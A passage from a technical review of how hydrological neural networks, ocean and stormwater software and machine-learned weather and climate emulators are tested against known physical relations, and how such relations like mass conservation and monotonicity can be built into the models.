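PET = 0.0029718 × (Tmax − Tmin) × exp(0.0342 × (Tmax + Tmin) + 1.216)

where Tmax and Tmin are the day's highest and lowest temperatures and PET is in centimetres. Raising both by 4 °C multiplies PET by exp(0.0342 × 8), an increase of about 31%, which is similar to the Hamon formula's response. The conceptual models therefore probably predicted too large a loss of flow. The continental LSTM's annual flow responded less to warming than theirs did, which may be an improvement, but the comparison cannot show whether its response was the right size. The regional LSTM responded even more strongly than the conceptual models, so it probably exaggerated the loss.

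A conceptual model with a poor PET formula can thus make the same mistake as an LSTM. Ley, Bormann and Casper (2025) found that the Haude formula worked well for the lowland Ems basin in Germany in the recent climate but was questionable for climate projections. They compared two conceptual models with two kinds of LSTM and found that the projected changes in flow depended on the model and its inputs. They also concluded that LSTMs need physical restrictions to behave plausibly beyond the range of their training data.

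### Does more varied training data help?

Hydrologists disagree about whether training an LSTM on a wider range of basins makes its response to climate change more realistic. The main comparisons are:

| Study | Training data | Result with the more varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Wi and Steinschneider, 2022 | 15 California basins or 531 US basins | Flow rose with warming in 5% of basins instead of 40% |
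| Wi and Steinschneider, 2024 | 141 Great Lakes basins or 531 US basins | Better seasonal timing, but the loss of flow was still too large |
| Reichert and colleagues | 211 low basins or all 671 | The response to warming in lowland basins got worse |
| Martel and colleagues | 148 northeastern basins or 1,148 across the continent | Higher accuracy and a weaker response to warming |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Wi and Steinschneider found that a national network can get the direction of change wrong less often than a regional one and still overstate the loss. The 5% and 40% also come from different sets of basins. Most of the 531 basins are unlike California's snowy basins, and none of the violations were in the East, so comparing the two percentages exaggerates the benefit of the extra data.

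It also matters which basins are added. Martel and colleagues added mostly warmer basins to a cold region, which gave the network examples of the climate it would have to predict. For their larger training sets, Reichert and colleagues added higher, snowier basins to the lowland ones. The added variety could therefore help in the first case and do harm in the second.

In both comparisons by Wi and Steinschneider, the national network differed in its weather data and inputs as well as its number of basins. Martel and colleagues changed only the training basins, but they had no test of whether the weaker response to warming was correct. A more decisive experiment would be to train the same network on several sets of basins and run the two-formula PET test on each trained version.

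Even a very large collection of real basins may not separate the effects of temperature and sunlight. Wi and Steinschneider suggest also training on simulations of a future climate, in which temperature, radiation and PET may be less closely linked. The training data would then include warming without the usual increase in sunlight, though the network could also learn any errors in the simulations.

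## Tests of atmosphere, ocean and stormwater models

Conventional ocean and stormwater simulators use equations that people chose and coded, so metamorphic tests of them mainly check for coding errors. Tests of learned atmosphere models check for wrong responses instead.

### A coding error in an ocean program

Hiremath, Claus and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models*, tested a short program that calculates the average kinetic energy of the ocean surface from a map of sea level. The program first works out the eastward current u and the northward current v from the slope of the surface:

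u = −(G/F) × ∂η/∂y

v = (G/F) × ∂η/∂x

where η is the sea level, G is the acceleration due to gravity and F measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. It then averages (u² + v²)/2 over the map.

The map is cyclic, so each edge joins the opposite one, but one of the program's two versions ignored this. The researchers used the equations to derive changes that should leave the energy the same. These included multiplying G and F by the same number, reversing the map, and shifting it so that whatever leaves one edge re-enters at the other. The faulty version violated only the two shift relations, one for each direction.

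To see why, suppose four points form a ring and the energy is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours, including the last point and the first.

| Sea levels | Correct program | Program that ignores the join |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0, 1, 3, 2 | 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 10 | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 |
| Reversed: 2, 3, 1, 0 | 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 10 | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 |
| Shifted: 2, 0, 1, 3 | 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10 | 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 |

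Reversing the ring leaves the same pair of points at the join, so the faulty program omits the same difference both times. Shifting the ring puts a different pair at the join.

### Searching for relations automatically

Deriving relations by hand takes an expert's time, so Hiremath and colleagues also designed an automatic search. To keep the search manageable, they considered only relations in which the output stays the same, and only input changes g of the form

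g(x) = Γx + β

where the matrix Γ multiplies and mixes the input values and β adds a fixed amount to each. Shifts and reversals both have this form. The search gives each candidate a cost, which it adds up over the possible inputs:

|f(g(x)) − f(x)| / (ε + product of the squared distances between g(x) and the result of each known change)

The fraction's numerator is small when the output barely changes. The denominator is small when the candidate resembles a change already on the list, which makes the fraction large, and the tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The list starts with "change nothing" because the search would otherwise keep finding that. The search alters a candidate at random, keeping every alteration that makes the fraction smaller and some that make it larger. When the fraction stops shrinking, the search adds the candidate to the list and starts again.

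The search found several relations, but the researchers suspect that each one combines several simpler relations. They describe the method as work in progress and do not report any faults it exposed. They found the missing join using relations they derived by hand.

Running such a search on a faulty program can hide the fault. In the ring example, shifting the points changes the faulty program's output from 6 to 9, so the search would reject the relation that exposes the error. The search could also accept a false relation. For example, if g replaces the last sea level with twice the third minus the last, 0, 1, 3, 2 becomes 0, 1, 3, 4. The faulty program still returns 6, and g would leave its output unchanged for any starting values. The correct program's output rises from 10 to 22, so a test based on this relation would pass the faulty program and fail the correct one.

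A relation taken from physics does not depend on the program's output, so errors in the program cannot affect it. The energy of a ring of points, for instance, is the same whichever point comes first. The tester can still misapply the physics, for example by shifting a map that has a coast at its edge.

Hiremath and colleagues suggested in 2020 that relations found by a search can still help to compare different implementations of the same software. If one version satisfies a relation and another violates it, the versions behave differently and someone should find out why.

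### Relations for a stormwater model

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Storm Water Management Model (SWMM) simulates how rain runs off urban land and through drains and sewers. In *I/O Associations in Scientific Software*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2021) counted 807 input and 164 output variables in SWMM's user manual, which makes more than 132,000 possible input-output pairs. A tester has to know which inputs affect which outputs before writing a metamorphic relation.

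The researchers looked for likely pairs of variables in the manual and in a user forum with about 17,000 posts. In the manual, they scored each pair by how close together the two variables appear. In the forum, they searched for variables that people mention together, using the same technique supermarkets use to find products that customers buy together. The results from the two sources tended to agree. The pairs that scored highest in the manual included rain barrels with runoff, and rainfall with hours of flooding.

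These scores suggest only that two variables are connected. The tester still has to work out that adding rain barrels should not increase runoff, and check that this is true of the drainage system.

*Finding metamorphic relations for scientific software* (2021) describes a fully automatic version that generates relations from the forum and validates them with SWMM's existing regression tests. Regression tests usually compare a program's new output with output that developers accepted earlier. If the accepted output is wrong, validation can reject a true relation or approve a false one, as a search can.

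Niu, one of Peng's co-authors, recommends running many simulations before choosing between competing relations. For example, one relation might require that widening a pipe never increases flooding, while another allows more flooding downstream. The results can then show which relation holds and where. Niu reports that this approach uncovered bugs, mismatches and constraints in SWMM.

### Disturbing the weather in Pangu-Weather

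Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. In 2023, soon after such models began to rival conventional forecasts, it was unclear whether they had learned how the atmosphere behaves or only which patterns tend to follow one another. Hakim and Masanam (2023) investigated this in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, using Pangu-Weather, a neural network that predicts global weather from the current state of the atmosphere. Neither they nor the researchers who ran the climate experiments described below call their experiments metamorphic tests, but the logic is the same, because each experiment compares a run with a changed run, and the effect of the change is known at least roughly.

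Hakim and Masanam started from average weather for the season, which has to stay constant if the effect of a disturbance is to stand out. The network would normally predict some change even from average weather, so they subtracted that change at every step:

next state = N(state) − [N(average) − average] + f

where N is the network's prediction and f is any extra heating. With no disturbance and no heating, the next state is again the average. They then made four kinds of change.

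| Change | Expected response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the tropical air by 0.1 °C a day | Winds converge along the equator, with a rotating circulation on either side, and waves spread towards the poles | The expected pattern, with stronger waves in the winter hemisphere |
| Add a trough of low pressure high above the western North Pacific in winter | A storm forms at the surface to the east, and further disturbances develop downstream | A surface storm within two days, and disturbances as far as North America by day 4 |
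| Lower the pressure surface at one height by 100 m, with no matching wind | Air moves towards the low, then the Earth's rotation turns it until it flows around the low | Wind nearly parallel to the pressure contours after 6 hours |
| Add a weak low over the tropical Atlantic in summer | A hurricane develops only if the low is strong enough and the air is moist | Growth only above about 5 hPa, and rapid decay in completely dry air |

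The effects of each local disturbance spread outwards gradually. The researchers had expected them to reach the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevented it.

For the unbalanced low, theory also gives a rough timescale. The Earth's rotation turns a freely swinging pendulum through a right angle in about

6 hours / sin(latitude)

which is 9.3 hours at 40° N. The network's wind turned at a similar rate.

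These results are encouraging but qualitative, and a wind that turns in the right direction can still settle at the wrong strength. Hakim and Masanam set no tolerance in advance and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model, so they had no clear threshold at which Pangu-Weather would have failed. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found Pangu-Weather and two similar models had difficulty representing the balance between wind and pressure.

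Chen and colleagues ran related tests on NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google that solves the equations for large-scale air motion and uses a neural network for processes such as clouds. They started it from 526 observed winter storms and compared the results with what happened next. NeuralGCM captured how the storms developed but made them too extensive. It also reproduced but exaggerated the distant effects of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. These tests judge the model against observations, so they are closer to ordinary forecast checks than to metamorphic tests.

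*Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) describes another test that adds heat to a network's predictions. The researchers calculated how extra carbon dioxide would heat each layer of air, then applied that heating at every six-hour step of ACE, the Allen Institute's climate emulator. Clark and colleagues report that, after changes to the network's design, rainfall and evaporation responded as expected. The experiment kept sea temperatures fixed, so it does not show what would happen once the ocean began to warm.

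### Warmer seas

Climate scientists have long tested physics-based models by warming the whole sea surface by the same amount. In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, Zhang and Merlis (2025) ran this test with 2 °C of warming on three learned models and on AM4, a physics-based model from a US government laboratory. The learned models were NeuralGCM; ACE2, a newer version of ACE; and NVIDIA's cBottle, which generates the weather directly from sea temperatures instead of stepping forward from the previous state.

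| Response to a 2 °C warmer sea | AM4 | NeuralGCM | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land warms more than sea | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tropical air warms more high up than near the surface | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Average rainfall increases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increase in extreme tropical rain per °C | 4.6% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| The planet loses more energy to space | Yes | Not an output | Yes, but less than in AM4 | No |

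The failures on land and high in the tropics are serious because theory explains both responses. Dry air near the ground has to warm more than moist air over the sea for the same warming of the air above. In the tropics, rising moist air releases more heat high in the atmosphere as the climate warms.

cBottle's energy result is physically impossible as a lasting response. In its output, the extra sunlight absorbed exceeded the extra heat lost to space, so a real ocean would have kept warming. When Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of the sea, its output correctly showed a loss of energy. Patches of warm water resemble El Niño events in the training data, but an ocean 2 °C warmer everywhere does not.

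The learned models did surprisingly well on average rainfall, coming close to the increase of about 3% per °C that theory and physics-based models predict. But Zhang and Merlis found two errors that partly cancelled out, so a test of average rainfall alone would have missed them. In the tropics, heavy rain usually begins once the air above a point holds about 50 mm of water. Warming should raise this threshold, but in some of the learned models it rose too little, which allowed too much rain. In the moistest air, all three learned models increased the rain less than AM4 did.

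Zhang and Merlis attribute NeuralGCM's better results to its physical equations, but these do not guarantee a realistic response to stronger warming. The developers reported in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) that the model's response to 4 °C of warming was very different from its response to 1 or 2 °C, and probably unrealistic. Chen and colleagues tested a later version with up to 4 °C of warming, using several runs at each level to average out random weather variations. Its global temperature and rainfall responded much as in physics-based models, though its upper atmosphere still responded differently.

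The larger comparison by Henn and colleagues, in which three of eight learned models cooled the land, also shows that a test that warms the sea can change different models' inputs in different ways. Sea temperature has no value over land, so developers have to choose what to put there. Some use a constant, which stays the same when the sea warms. DLESyM, from the University of Washington and NVIDIA, uses values from the surrounding sea, so its land inputs warmed too. Its strong land warming is therefore weaker evidence that it has learned how the sea warms the land. Henn and colleagues found that these choices do not fully explain the differences between models.

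Missing parts of the climate system can also distort a model's response. CAMulator, which emulates a physics-based US model, was too cold at high latitudes when the sea was warmer than in its training data. Chapman, Schreck and colleagues (2025) suggest in *CAMulator* that this is because the emulator has no land or sea ice that can respond to the warming.

### More carbon dioxide

Another test raises CO₂ while holding sea temperature fixed, to isolate the responses that don't depend on ocean warming. CO₂ cools the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, within weeks, but the surface warms slowly because the ocean takes years to heat up. In *ACE2*, which introduced the emulator of that name, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that its separate responses to sea temperature and CO₂ were "not entirely realistic".

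Clark and colleagues abruptly quadrupled CO₂ in a physics-based simulator with a simplified ocean, starting from 36 different dates, and did the same in emulators of it. In the simulator, the stratosphere cooled by about 7.5 °C over 60 days while the air below warmed only slightly. In an older emulator, the stratosphere finished cooling in under 15 days, and within about 90 days the lower atmosphere had reached the climate that should follow only after the ocean has fully warmed. Rainfall in that emulator initially dropped by almost 1 mm a day, roughly ten times as much as in the simulator.

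That emulator was trained only on climates in which sea temperature was consistent with the CO₂ level, so its training data never included a cold ocean under high CO₂. The version trained with randomly varying CO₂, which also handled a warmer sea well, closely matched the simulator's temperatures and rainfall. It reproduced the drop in reflected sunlight that occurs as clouds thin, although it does not output clouds.

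Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, ran the reverse test on a version of ACE2 trained on ERA5. They ran the model 37 times with observed sea temperatures and constant CO₂. The table compares its land warming from 1981 to 2014 with that in the closest equivalent runs of physics-based models, which hold CO₂ and other human influences at pre-industrial levels.

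| | Physics-based models | ACE2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed sea temperatures and CO₂ | 0.90 °C | Similar to the observed warming |
| Observed sea temperatures, CO₂ held constant | 0.60 °C | No warming |

ERA5 shows 0.96 °C of warming. In the physics-based models, the warmer sea accounts for about two-thirds of the land warming, whereas in ACE2 all of it is due to CO₂.

The emulator avoided this mistake when Baxter and colleagues examined a wave pattern in Europe's summer winds that has strengthened since 1981. When CO₂ was held constant, 31% of the trend remained in one measure of the pattern and 68% in another, compared with 31% and 69% in the physics-based models. Both kinds of model underestimated the trend overall.

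When CO₂ is left out of the inputs, a model can also learn a false cause for stratospheric cooling. Most of the learned models in the study simulated this cooling even though they received no information about CO₂ or ozone, its main causes. The sea warmed over the same years, so a model can use sea temperature in place of the missing causes, much as the invented river model used temperature in place of unmeasured wetness. This could explain why NeuralGCM's stratosphere cooled far more than AM4's when Zhang and Merlis warmed the simulated sea.

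A model can also reproduce the historical record without responding correctly to any input. The wind high above the equator reverses direction in a cycle of a little over two years, which arises within the atmosphere and does not depend on sea temperature. Wind speeds there in cBottle had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones up to 2014, when its training data ended, and −0.1 afterwards, apparently because the model had memorised the timing of the cycle.

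### Theory and comparison between models

Some of these tests check a model against an answer expected from theory, others only check whether it behaves like another model, and many do both.

| Test | What theory establishes | What depends on comparing models |
|---|---|---|
| Shift a cyclic ocean map | The energy stays exactly the same | Nothing |
| Lower the pressure without adding wind | The wind turns to flow around the low within hours | The exact wind speeds |
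| Warm the sea | Land warms more than sea, and the planet loses more energy | How much more the land warms, and how clouds and tropical winds change |
| Raise CO₂ | The stratosphere cools quickly and the surface warms slowly | The size of the changes in rainfall and cloud |

Physics-based models are an imperfect standard for the last column. Baxter and colleagues found that, from 1981 to 2014, the upper air in the tropics warmed almost twice as much in these models as in ERA5. A learned model that warms this air less than AM4 does could therefore be closer to the truth, though one with no extra warming there still conflicts with theory. Physics-based models' predictions for the large-scale tropical circulation range from no weakening to a weakening of 4% per °C, so disagreement with any one of them is weak evidence that a learned model is wrong.

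The standard for judging an emulator is clearer when it was trained on a simulator's output, as in Clark and colleagues' experiments. The emulator is meant to reproduce the simulator, so any difference between them beyond chance variation is an error. But an emulator that matched the simulator perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes about the real climate.

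## Building known relations into the model

Developers can also build a relation into a model to make the right response more likely or to rule out a wrong one. The main methods differ in what they guarantee.

| Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Penalise violations during training | None, though violations usually become rarer and smaller near the sampled pairs |
| Train on constructed input pairs | None beyond the pairs the model has learned |
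| Make the network monotonic by design | The prediction never moves in the wrong direction, whatever the input |
| Make the network conserve mass | Water never appears or disappears unaccounted for |
| Put a neural network inside physical equations | Whatever the equations imply, however the network sets their parameters |

### Penalties and constructed pairs

A penalty is an extra term in the loss function. For the relation that more rain never lowers the flow, the loss could be

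loss = mean of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ × mean of max(0, f(xⱼ) − f(g(xⱼ)))²

The first part is the ordinary squared error on observed cases. In the second part, g adds rain to a sampled input xⱼ, and the max is zero unless the prediction falls. The weight λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes a violation. The sampled inputs don't need observed flows, so they can include storms larger than any on record.

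Training balances the penalty against the fit, so violations can remain even at the sampled pairs. Suppose a record contains two storms that differ only in their rain. The first brought 40 mm and a measured peak of 120 m³/s, and the second brought 44 mm but a peak of 112 m³/s, because the gauge was imprecise. If the penalty covers this pair, the predictions with the smallest loss still fall by

8 / (1 + 4λ)

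which is 8 m³/s without a penalty, 1.6 when λ is 1 and 0.2 when λ is 10, but never zero. Penalising the fall itself instead of its square would remove it once the weight was large enough.

Neither version rules out violations outside the sampled pairs. Suppose the developer samples storms of 20, 40, 60 and 80 mm and compares each with a storm 10% larger. A model that predicted 150 m³/s for 50 mm and 140 m³/s for 55 mm would receive no penalty, because no sampled pair covers that range. A model whose predictions fell as storms grew beyond 88 mm would also receive none. Sampling more pairs would narrow the gaps but not close them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* that penalties do not guarantee physical consistency when the model makes predictions.

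Penalties also need tuning. *Reconstruction of Global Groundwater Storage Anomaly from GRACE Satellite Gravimetry* (2026) describes a penalty that pulls the average predicted groundwater trend in each of 233 basins towards the observed trend. The researchers tried five weights, and the results did not change steadily as the weight increased. They also had to calculate the penalty over all of a basin's map cells at once, because noise would have obscured it in small random batches.

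The developer can add constructed cases to the training data instead of using a penalty. In the invented river where temperature always matched PET, one such case would raise temperature by 1 and leave PET and flow unchanged. The two coefficients must add up to −2 to fit the record, and the temperature coefficient must be zero to fit the new case, so only −2·PET fits both. A neural network would need many such cases and could still respond wrongly to inputs unlike any of them.

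This method requires a target value for each constructed input. An exact symmetry provides one, since a mirrored channel has a mirrored flow, but a directional relation gives only the direction of the change. If the developer uses a conceptual model to estimate the flow after 10% more rain, the network will also learn that model's errors in the size of the response.

### Networks that are monotonic by design

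A simple network with one layer of units calculates

f(x, z) = Σ vₖ × s(wₖx + uₖz + bₖ)

where x is rainfall, z stands for the other inputs, s is a function that never decreases, and training sets the weights v, w, u and b. The slope with respect to rainfall is

Σ vₖ × wₖ × s′(wₖx + uₖz + bₖ)

If the developer constrains v and w to be nonnegative, every term is zero or more, so the prediction never falls as rainfall rises. This holds even for storms far larger than any in the training data. The weights u can have either sign, so the network can still learn how the other inputs affect the prediction.

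Restricting the weights in this way does not guarantee that an LSTM is monotonic, because an LSTM multiplies signals together. Its gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of a stored value passes through. If the stored value is −2, opening the gate from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the result from −1 to −1.2. A developer therefore has to use a different design or check the trained network, by formal proof if it is small enough. Sharma and Wehrheim's results show that even designs that are supposed to be monotonic are worth checking.

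Guaranteeing a relation causes errors where the relation has exceptions. For example, a network that is monotonic in every hour cannot reproduce the brief drop in flow that can occur when a larger flood passes sooner. The developer could instead apply the design to a model of peak flow.

### How a mass-conserving LSTM works

Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, redesigned the LSTM so that its memory cells hold amounts of water. Each day, the network makes three calculations:

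m = R·c + i·x

outflow = o × m

new storage = (1 − o) × m

Here c is the water in each cell from the day before and x is the day's precipitation. The input gate i divides the precipitation between the cells in shares that add up to 1. The matrix R moves stored water between cells, and each of its columns also adds up to 1, so this step loses no water. The output gate o then releases a fraction of each cell's water, and the rest stays. In river models, one cell collects losses such as evaporation, and the predicted flow is the total outflow from all the other cells.

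For example, a network might have one soil cell holding 60 mm of water and an empty loss cell. On a day with 10 mm of rain, the input gate sends 8 mm to the soil cell and 2 mm to the loss cell, and R moves 5% of the stored water (3 mm) from the soil cell to the loss cell. The soil cell then holds 65 mm and the loss cell 5 mm. If the output gate releases 10% of the water in the soil cell and all of the water in the loss cell, 6.5 mm flows into the river, 5 mm is lost and 58.5 mm remains. These add up to 70 mm, the 60 mm originally stored plus the 10 mm of rain.

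Temperature is not an amount of water, so it enters the network only through the gates and R. Training determines how the gates and R respond to temperature. The table shows two possible responses to warming for the same day.

| | Moved from soil to loss cell | Flow | Losses | Remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original day | 5% | 6.5 mm | 5.0 mm | 58.5 mm | 70 mm |
| Warmer, network A | 8% | 6.3 mm | 6.8 mm | 56.9 mm | 70 mm |
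| Warmer, network B | 2% | 6.7 mm | 3.2 mm | 60.1 mm | 70 mm |

Both networks conserve water perfectly, but network B predicts more flow after warming. Conservation fixes the total amount of water but not how it is divided between the river and losses. This is why MC-LSTM could still predict too large a drop in flow in the Great Lakes tests.

Wang and colleagues found another wrong split of water in two mass-conserving networks that divide a snowy Colorado basin of 3,688 km² into a grid. The losses should have resembled evaporation, which is low in winter, but they followed precipitation, with a monthly correlation above 0.9. They peaked around February and almost vanished in summer. The networks were removing winter snow as losses instead of storing it until spring. The stricter network then had too little water left and underestimated the flow in June.

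MC-LSTM, a mass-conserving network, can learn to represent stored snow, though its design does not require it to. Hoedt and colleagues found that in one basin, the water in a few of its cells closely tracked the snowpack in an established snow model, even though the network had never received snow data.

### Neural networks inside physical equations

In a hybrid model, a neural network supplies part of a physical model, often the parameters of a conceptual one. Hydrologists call such a model differentiable if software can calculate how a small change in any parameter affects the final error. Gradient descent can then train the network through the physical equations.

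A network that resets the parameters every day can undo what the equations seem to guarantee. Suppose a single water store releases

flow = S / k

where S is the stored water and k is a parameter in days. With 100 mm stored and k at 20, the flow is 5 mm a day. Another 10 mm of rain raises it to 5.5 mm if k stays the same. But if the network responds to the rain by raising k to 25, the flow falls to 4.4 mm. The model still conserves water, and the equation still gives more flow for more storage at any fixed k, yet the whole model violates the rainfall relation.

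In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) examined how much the equations constrain hybrid models. They paired LSTMs with three conceptual models for 671 British basins: a standard one, a single bucket, and a deliberately unrealistic "Nonsense" model in which rain enters the deepest store first and moves up through the soil. All three hybrids were far more accurate than the conceptual models alone. None beat a plain LSTM, but the single-bucket hybrid came closest.

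In one basin, the LSTM had largely bypassed two of the Nonsense model's stores, which was not apparent from the accuracy score. The LSTM kept the soil store's capacity close to the amount of water already there, so any new water spilled straight into the river.

The researchers also measured entropy, which here measures how widely the LSTM's internal values vary. In a synthetic trial where the equations were exact, the LSTM held the parameters almost constant at their true values, and its entropy was low. In the British basins, the plain LSTM had the lowest entropy 91% of the time, which suggests that the equations usually made prediction harder. Among the hybrids, the Nonsense model had the lowest median entropy, so low entropy does not show that a model's physics is right.

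These results concern accuracy in the historical climate. In Bohl and colleagues' European comparison, a hybrid model was less accurate than an LSTM but better at matching how average flow changed in warmer years. A developer who wants climate projections may reasonably prefer the hybrid.

### Effects on accuracy

LSTMs that conserve mass have usually been slightly less accurate than standard LSTMs. In Hoedt and colleagues' comparison on 447 American basins, the median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) was 0.744 for the mass-conserving MC-LSTM and 0.763 for the standard LSTM. MC-LSTM was slightly better on the highest 2% of flows, underestimating them by 14.7%, compared with 15.7% for the standard LSTM.

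That advantage did not carry over to extreme floods. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) trained models for 498 basins only on years whose largest flood was of a size expected at least once every five years. They then tested the models on years with rarer floods. Both the LSTM and the MC-LSTM predicted these years better than a calibrated conceptual model, but the MC-LSTM did worse than the LSTM. The researchers had expected the opposite, because an LSTM can "forget" water from an unusually large storm. The journal has since published a correction, which is worth reading before relying on the paper's detailed figures.

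They explain the result by noting that a constraint can only shrink the set of functions a network can represent, so it improves predictions only if it helps training find a better function within that set. This argument about accuracy is sound, but there are other reasons to add a constraint. When many functions fit the record equally well, as with temperature and PET, a true constraint can exclude those that respond wrongly, though this benefit will not show up in the held-out score.

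Some recent results favour constrained models. Wang and colleagues trained three networks on 532 basins and compared them at the outlet of the Colorado basin. One was MCR-LSTM, a relaxed version of MC-LSTM that can add or remove water.

| Training data | LSTM | MC-LSTM | MCR-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 532 basins | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| This basin only | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

With the larger training set, the LSTM followed changes in flow best but overestimated the total by 30%, compared with 17% for MC-LSTM and 10% for MCR-LSTM. The order reversed when the networks learned from this basin alone, so a single river is weak evidence that constraints help in general. In *Extracting Interpretable Representation of Catchment Hydrological Processes with Deep Learning* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues enforced mass conservation through the loss function in three Taiwanese catchments. They report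 accuracy comparable to or higher than that of both hybrids and plain LSTMs.

### When the rainfall record is wrong

Recorded data may violate conservation of water even though the real river basin conserves it. Suppose 1,200 mm of rain and snow falls on a basin in a year, 400 mm evaporates and 800 mm reaches the river. Wind blows snow past the gauges, so they record only 900 mm. A model that conserves the recorded water can match the river's flow only by cutting evaporation to 100 mm. If it gets evaporation right, its predicted flow is 300 mm too low. An unconstrained network can fit the record by learning that the river carries about eight-ninths of the recorded precipitation.

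The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that such errors might explain why deep learning outperforms conceptual models, which must conserve water. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 530 American basins, using two weather datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, that differ in long-term precipitation. Daymet probably overestimates it in the East.

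| Median NSE | LSTM | MC-LSTM | Conceptual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

If data errors were the main problem, MC-LSTM should have done about as badly as the conceptual model, but with Daymet, conserving mass accounts for only about a twelfth of the gap between the conceptual model and the LSTM. The researchers conclude that the constraint reduces overall skill, partly because MC-LSTM's predictions shared less information with the measured flows. The loss is small and inconsistent, though. The LSTM had a better KGE than MC-LSTM in 323 of 531 basins with Daymet, but in only 249 with NLDAS.

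The experiment may also understate the harm bad data can do. MC-LSTM can cope with overestimated rain by sending surplus water to its loss cell, but it has no source of water to replace missing rain.

MCR-LSTM addresses this problem. *A Mass Conservation Relaxed (MCR) LSTM Model for Streamflow Simulation Across CONUS* (2025) reports that the model outperformed MC-LSTM, but not the plain LSTM, across 531 American basins. In the West, its corrections suggested that basins were receiving water beyond the recorded precipitation. *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems* (2023) describes a related model that learned to add water when recorded precipitation exceeded about 130 mm, possibly because gauges miss some of the heaviest rain. This correction improved the model's overall accuracy only slightly.

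A model may add water to compensate for its own flaws rather than for errors in the record. In Colorado, the relaxed version of Wang and colleagues' gridded network added water in May and June, which made up for the snow it had wrongly discarded in winter. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) likewise attributes much of the water its model adds in the mountainous West to the model's lack of a snow process.

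### Testing a model with built-in relations

Once a developer has built a relation into a model, passing a test of that relation is no longer independent evidence that the model has learned how the river works. If the design guarantees the relation, the test can fail only because of a coding error. If the developer instead penalized violations during training, new pairs sampled in the same way as the training pairs show whether training succeeded. Pairs from outside the training range, such as larger storms, are more informative.

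Building a wrong relation into a model causes errors that tests of that relation can't detect. Suppose a developer forces a model of a glacier-fed river never to predict more flow after warming. While the glacier is melting, warming increases the flow, so the model will pass every test of the relation and be wrong each time. If the developer had only tested for the relation, a violation might have prompted someone to ask whether it was true, as happened with the date-formatting program. Building it in removes that warning, so a developer should be more certain of a relation before enforcing it than before testing for it.

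Developers who build known relations into a model need to hold others back for testing, just as they hold back some of the data. The relations they hold back must not follow from the ones they enforce. For example, if a network's design prevents more rain from lowering the predicted flow, testing that relation with 20% more rain instead of 10% gives no new information.

| Built into the model | Still worth testing |
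|---|---|
| More rain never lowers the flow | Whether the rise is too large or too small, and the response to warming |
| Water is conserved | Whether losses rise with PET, and whether snow stays in storage until spring |
| Flow never rises with PET | Whether temperature has an effect of its own when PET is fixed |

The test with two PET formulas was informative about MC-LSTM because nothing in the network's design determined the result.

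Relations kept for testing can also lose their independence. If a developer adjusts a model until it satisfies one of them, the developer has in effect trained the model on that relation. A final check then needs relations that were not used in those adjustments, preferably chosen by someone who did not build the model.
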